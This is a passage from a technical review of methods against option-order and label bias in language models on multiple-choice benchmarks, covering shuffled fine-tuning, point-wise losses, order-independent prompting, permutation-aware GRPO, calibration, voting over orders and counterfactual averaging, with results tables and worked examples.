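| ARC, permuted copies | 67.6% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| MedMCQA, no fine-tuning | 38.0% | 1.6% | 17.3% |
| MedMCQA, original order | 45.0% | 14.4% | 26.7% |
| MedMCQA, permuted copies | 46.8% | 26.1% | 29.0% |

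Permuted training reduced the vulnerability more than is apparent from the raw scores, but did not eliminate it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it cut the shortfall beyond what chance would produce from 12 points to about three on MedMCQA and from 20 points to nine on ARC.

The permuted runs may also have trained for much longer. If each question appeared in all 24 orders, as the description suggests, one pass contained 24 times as many examples. The extra training could explain part of the 16-point rise in ordinary accuracy on ARC. A model trained on the original order for the same number of steps would have been a fairer control.

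### Negative examples and a point-wise loss

Xue and colleagues changed the loss rather than the order of the training options. Their method, point-wise intelligent feedback, uses a target that contains both the option's letter and its text, such as "B. Mercury".

The first step is to give the letter more weight, because it is only one of several tokens in the target. Xue and colleagues add this term to the ordinary loss:

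$$0.1\,(1-p_s)^2\,(-\log p_s),$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of the correct letter. At $p_s = 0.1$ the term is 0.19, and at $p_s = 0.9$ it is about 0.0001, so it mainly affects questions on which the model gives the right letter a low probability.

The second step makes a negative example by pairing the content of a wrong option with a randomly chosen letter. For the planet question, this could be "B. Venus", which has the right letter but the wrong content, or "A. Venus", which matches the printed list but is still the wrong answer. Training against these examples therefore discourages wrong answers as well as wrong bindings between letters and contents.

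The third step penalises a negative example only while its likelihood is above a threshold $\lambda$. The description of the method implies the loss

$$L_{\text{neg}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t^- \mid x, y_{<t}^-) - \log\lambda\right),$$

where $y^-$ is the negative example and $n$ is its length in tokens. (One printed version of this formula has the opposite sign, which would make wrong answers more likely.) If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the tokens of "B. Venus" have a geometric mean probability of 0.05, the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. Once that mean falls to 0.01, the loss is zero and the example has no further effect.

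The table shows the MMLU results at each of these steps. Mean change is the average absolute change in accuracy when all the correct answers move to the same letter.

| Training | 7B mean change | 7B accuracy | 13B mean change | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 7.7 points | 54.6% | 3.8 points | 59.2% |
| Letter and text | 4.7 points | 53.8% | 5.6 points | 58.6% |
| With extra weight on the letter | 3.0 points | 54.4% | 3.1 points | 58.7% |
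| With negative examples as well | 2.7 points | 55.0% | 3.0 points | 60.0% |
| Shuffled copies at equal cost | 2.7 points | 54.3% | – | – |

For the 7B model, the full method did no better than plain shuffling on the mean change. Its accuracy was 0.7 points higher, but only one model of each kind was trained, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Shuffling had a smaller mean change in science and mathematics (2.0 points against 3.7), while the point-wise loss had a smaller mean change in the humanities (3.9 against 5.9).

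Most of the reduction also came from the training stages before the negative examples were introduced. When Xue and colleagues skipped those stages and applied the point-wise loss directly to the pretrained 7B model, the mean change was 7.9 points, no better than training on the letter alone. The full method starts from the model already fine-tuned with extra weight on the letter, but the 7B model still scored 49.5% with the correct answers under A and 58.4% with them under D.

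Negative examples can be useful when shuffling would make a question nonsensical, for example because one option refers to those above it. Otherwise, these results give little reason to prefer the more complicated loss. Xue and colleagues also tried DPO on the 7B model, with a mean change of 5.0 points.

### Input without an order

Training on shuffled options makes a model less sensitive to their order, but changing the input can guarantee that order has no effect. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) introduced *set-based prompting*, which gives the options parallel positions and prevents them from attending to one another, much like the parallel layout above. The model then performs the same computation for every order of the options, so the flip rate is zero.

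The guarantee doesn't make the answers right. A pretrained model has never seen text in this form, and its accuracy can fall. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained Llama 2 7B and its chat version on MMLU questions in the set format to make it familiar. They scored each option by the average log-probability of its text and used a margin loss:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (p - \max_i n_i)\bigr),$$

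where $p$ is the score of the correct option and the $n_i$ are the scores of the wrong ones. If the correct option scores −2.0 and the best wrong one −2.3, the loss is 0.7. It reaches zero when the correct option leads by a full point.

With this loss, accuracy in the set format rose on all three benchmarks tested. The MMLU score came from the training questions, so only the CommonsenseQA and ARC results are evidence that the improvement generalises. On CommonsenseQA, the fine-tuned models beat a generous baseline, the share of questions that the original model got right in at least one of two orders.

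Training with ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy. Brown and McIlroy explain that it raises the probability of the correct text without explicitly lowering that of the wrong texts. Two long options can therefore both become more probable. This explanation doesn't apply in the same way to a single-letter target, because a higher probability for B leaves less for A, C and D.

The main comparison tests every fine-tuned model in the set format, which was unfamiliar to the control models because they were trained on ordinary prompts. It therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing order independence over ordinary fine-tuning. The method also suits only material whose order doesn't matter. When Brown and McIlroy divided company reports into four parallel groups of sentences, the summaries became clearly worse, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did not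 help.

### Rewards that compare several orders

Reinforcement learning can also train on shuffled options, but a model that always answers A recovers slowly under ordinary GRPO because all its sampled answers to a question earn the same reward.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this bias by comparing samples across different orders of the same question. The method uses the four rotations of the answer options and the reversed list, and subtracts the average reward across all these orders from each sample's reward. An answer of A can then earn a positive advantage in an order where it is right and a negative one where it is wrong, so the model learns to connect the letter with the content of the option.

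A second reward encourages consistency. Besides +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a sample gets +1 if its content is the single most common choice across all five orders, and −1 otherwise. This also rewards agreement on a wrong answer. Consider a model that always answers A to the planet question:

| Order | Content under A | Correctness | Consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus, Mercury, Earth, Mars | Venus | −1 | −1 | −2 |
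| Mercury, Earth, Mars, Venus | Mercury | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Earth, Mars, Venus, Mercury | Earth | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Mars, Venus, Mercury, Earth | Mars | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Mars, Earth, Mercury, Venus | Mars | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Mars comes first in two orders, so it is the most common choice and gets as much reward as Mercury. Few models are this extreme, but the example is a reason to use only the four rotations, or a smaller consistency reward, for a model that keeps choosing the same letter.

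The experiments started from models that had not collapsed. On TinyMMLU, a 100-question sample of MMLU, plurality agreement over all 24 orders rose as follows:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

For two of the three models, ordinary GRPO accounted for most of the increase. Permutation-aware GRPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO was often larger when the models judged which of two responses was better. On one such benchmark, PreferenceBench, Qwen3-8B made the same choice in both orders 77.3% of the time after ordinary GRPO and 89.6% of the time after permutation-aware GRPO.

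Training with all 24 orders instead of five raised the majority-vote score of Llama 3.1 8B on TinyMMLU from 75% to 77%, or two questions, but took nearly five times as much computation. The trained model also remained sensitive to order. On JudgeBench, another set of paired responses, its choices agreed 79.0% of the time when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. Without matching figures for the model before training, we can't tell which kind of sensitivity fell more.

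### Dividing out a label preference

A developer who can't retrain a model can try to correct its probabilities. Calibration estimates how much the model favours each label regardless of the question, then divides that preference out:

$$\tilde p(\ell \mid x) \propto \frac{p(\ell \mid x)}{\text{prior}(\ell)}.$$

Suppose the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter. On one question, the model gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.15, C 0.35 and D 0.10. Dividing each probability by its letter's prior gives 1.00, 0.75, 1.75 and 0.50, so the answer changes from A to C.

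The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the prior. *Contextual calibration* averages the model's probabilities over inputs with no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. *Batch calibration* averages each label's log-probability over a set of unlabelled test questions, then subtracts that average from the label's log-probability on each question. Like the centring of scores described earlier, this subtraction would remove real information if one label were correct more often than the others.

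*PriDe*, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues proposed in their 2023 study of 20 models, estimates a prior from a small sample of questions, each run with its answer options in several orders. According to Jeong and colleagues, 5% of the data is enough. If those questions are run in four rotations and the rest are run once, the average is 1.15 passes per question.

A single prior cannot correct a model's preference for a letter if the preferred letter depends on the question or on the arrangement of the wrong options. When Zong and colleagues applied PriDe to Llama 2 7B on MMLU, accuracy in the original order rose from 40.9% to 42.6%, but the share of questions the model got right in every order rose only from 6.2% to 6.4%. Contextual calibration lowered that share to 5.2%.

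Calibration is more promising when a strong learned preference is the same on every question. In the always-A classifier described earlier, A's intercept led by 4.8 and the content contributed 0.9. Subtracting the intercept would let the content decide the answer again. Calibration would recover nothing if the model had stopped using the content altogether.

### Voting over orders

In voting, the model answers the same question in several orders and the developer combines the answers by content, without having to estimate a prior. In a simple model where an option's score is the sum of content, label and position terms, averaging the log-probabilities over all $K$ rotations cancels the label and position preferences exactly, because each option's content appears once in every place.

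Averaging each answer's scores across orderings is more effective than counting how often it wins. Suppose a question has four planets as options, and each appears under A in one of four orderings. Mercury's content scores 0.5, the other planets' content scores zero, and the model adds 1.0 to whichever planet is under A. The planet under A always wins, so the vote is a four-way tie. Averaging picks Mercury, which scores 0.75 against 0.25 for each of the others.

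Ties like this may explain why, in experiments by Zong and colleagues, Falcon 7B scored 31.7% on MMLU in the original order but 4.4% by majority vote over all orders. Falcon 7B strongly favours A, and a score so far below chance suggests that ties counted as errors. For Llama 2 70B, which has a much weaker preference, voting raised accuracy from 64.7% to 65.4%.

Voting can help only on questions where the order changes the answer. Ok and colleagues show that the flip rate also limits how much accuracy can differ between any two rotations, so voting can gain little when the rate is low, and it may not help even when the rate is high. In *Maya a1*, a quarter of the released model's answers flipped, but a confidence-weighted vote raised its accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7% and took 4.1 times the computation. Most errors were the same in every order.

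Hanna and Feng got somewhat better results. According to Khan and colleagues' summary of their work, voting over rotations often improved accuracy, but two strategies without option letters did not reliably improve it.

The main drawback of running a question in several orders is the number of passes. A four-option question takes 24 passes to cover every order and four to cover only the rotations. A random sample of orders can take fewer passes, but its result still depends on which orders are drawn. For long lists, *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* describes a method that needs fewer passes. The model first scores each option separately, which makes the order irrelevant, and keeps a shorter list. It then votes over the rotations of that list. Keeping five of 100 options takes six passes, instead of 100 to rotate the full list, but the method can't recover a correct option that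 it discards in the first step.

Another way to save passes is to run reordered versions only of the questions on which the model is unsure. *Maya a1* grouped questions by the model's confidence, averaged over all orders, and found a flip rate of 54% in the least confident third and 8% in the most confident third. Confidence from a single pass may be a poorer guide.

### Changing the shortcut and averaging the answers

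Voting over orders is one case of a more general method. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes editing an input so that a known shortcut takes each of its possible values, then averaging the model's predictions. For option order, the edit is a rearrangement. For a person's gender in a biography, one language model rewrote the text and another checked the result.

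The two tasks tested shortcuts other than option order. In one, models graded maths solutions that ended with a user saying that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. In the other, models decided from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender.

The shortcut strength $p$ is the share of incorrect solutions that came with the opinion "incorrect", and $1-p$ is the share of correct solutions that came with the same opinion. For the biographies, $p$ is the share of attorneys who were men and $1-p$ the share of paralegals who were. At $p = 0.5$ the shortcut is useless, and at 0.95 it is right 95% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned six models at each of three strengths, then tested them on data with the correlation reversed.

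The next table gives the average AUROC when the training loss covered only the answer. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The balanced models, trained on data without the correlation, were evaluated on the same tests.

| Task and strength | No correction | Average over edits | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
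| Maths, 0.50 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Maths, 0.75 | 0.585 | 0.796 | 0.790 |
| Maths, 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Occupation, 0.75 | 0.837 | 0.886 | 0.947 |
| Occupation, 0.95 | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Averaging worked well in most settings, but it did not match balanced training on maths when the shortcut was strongest. The theory behind the method assumes that the model has learned how the content predicts the label and has only added the shortcut to that. If a strong shortcut reduces what the model learns from the content, as the vanishing gradient suggests, averaging over edits cannot restore what the model didn't learn.

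A good ranking can also coexist with poor decisions. At a strength of 0.95, accuracy on the maths task was 6.4% without correction, 52.1% with averaging and 71.5% after balanced training. The theory suggests why averaging did so little for accuracy. Each opinion shifts the log-odds that the solution is correct by

$$\lambda(s) = \ln\frac{P(s \mid \text{correct})}{P(s \mid \text{incorrect})}.$$

This is −2.94 for the opinion "incorrect" and +2.94 for both of the others. If the content leaves even odds, the three predictions are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, which average 0.65. The method therefore leans towards "correct", and a solution's average falls below 0.5 only if the content makes it at least about 86% likely to be wrong. The averages could still rank incorrect solutions below correct ones, but the developer would have to find a better cut-off than 0.5. Rotating options doesn't cause this imbalance,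 because each option appears once in every position.

Matton and colleagues also weight the edits by how probable each edited text is to the model, which can correct the imbalance if those probabilities reflect the training data. This did better than equal weights on both tasks when the models had trained on the input text as well as the answer. Equal weights ranked examples better after answer-only training, the usual form of supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary batch calibration left the maths AUROC at 0.077, because subtracting the same amount from every example's score doesn't change the ranking.

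### What each method leaves in place

None of these studies tested all four habits, so the last two columns of this table are based partly on how the methods work. $K$ is the number of options.

| Method | What it needs | Passes per answer | Habits it can reduce | Habits it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling contents on every pass | Labelled data and fine-tuning | 1 | Label and position bias, remembered letters, fixed mappings | Remembered content |
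| Point-wise loss | Labelled data and an extra training stage | 1 | Label and position bias | Item memorisation, fixed mappings |
| Order-independent input | Access to the model's code, and usually fine-tuning | 1 | Position bias | Label bias, item memorisation, fixed mappings |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | Checkable answers and many samples per question | 1 | Label and position bias, remembered letters, fixed mappings | Remembered content |
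| Calibration | Label probabilities and a sample of inputs | About 1 | Constant label or position bias | Item memorisation, fixed mappings |
| Voting over rotations | Options that can change places | $K$ | Label and position bias | Item memorisation, fixed mappings |
| Counterfactual averaging | A known shortcut and a way to edit it | One per shortcut value | The chosen shortcut | All the others |

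Shuffling is the obvious first choice for a developer who controls the training data. It needs no new labels, adds no computation at inference, and matched the point-wise loss on the mean change. Shuffling before training is also much safer than repairing a model afterwards, since some of the always-A models kept part of their preference after retraining on shuffled questions.

In classification, the shuffle has to change which category each label stands for, as in the safety classifiers trained on shuffled category numbers. If "1 = violence" and "2 = fraud" only move to different lines, the model can still rely on 2 always meaning fraud. Voting over swapped definitions after training can't repair this. If the model still writes 2 for fraud after the swap, its answer counts as fraud under one definition and violence under the other, so the votes cancel.

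A model that has memorized the text of a correct answer can still pick it out under any method that only reorders or relabels the options, including voting across different orders. To make that memory less useful, a developer has to change the questions, for example by training on "Which planet is farthest from the Sun?" alongside the original question, with the same four options and a different correct answer.
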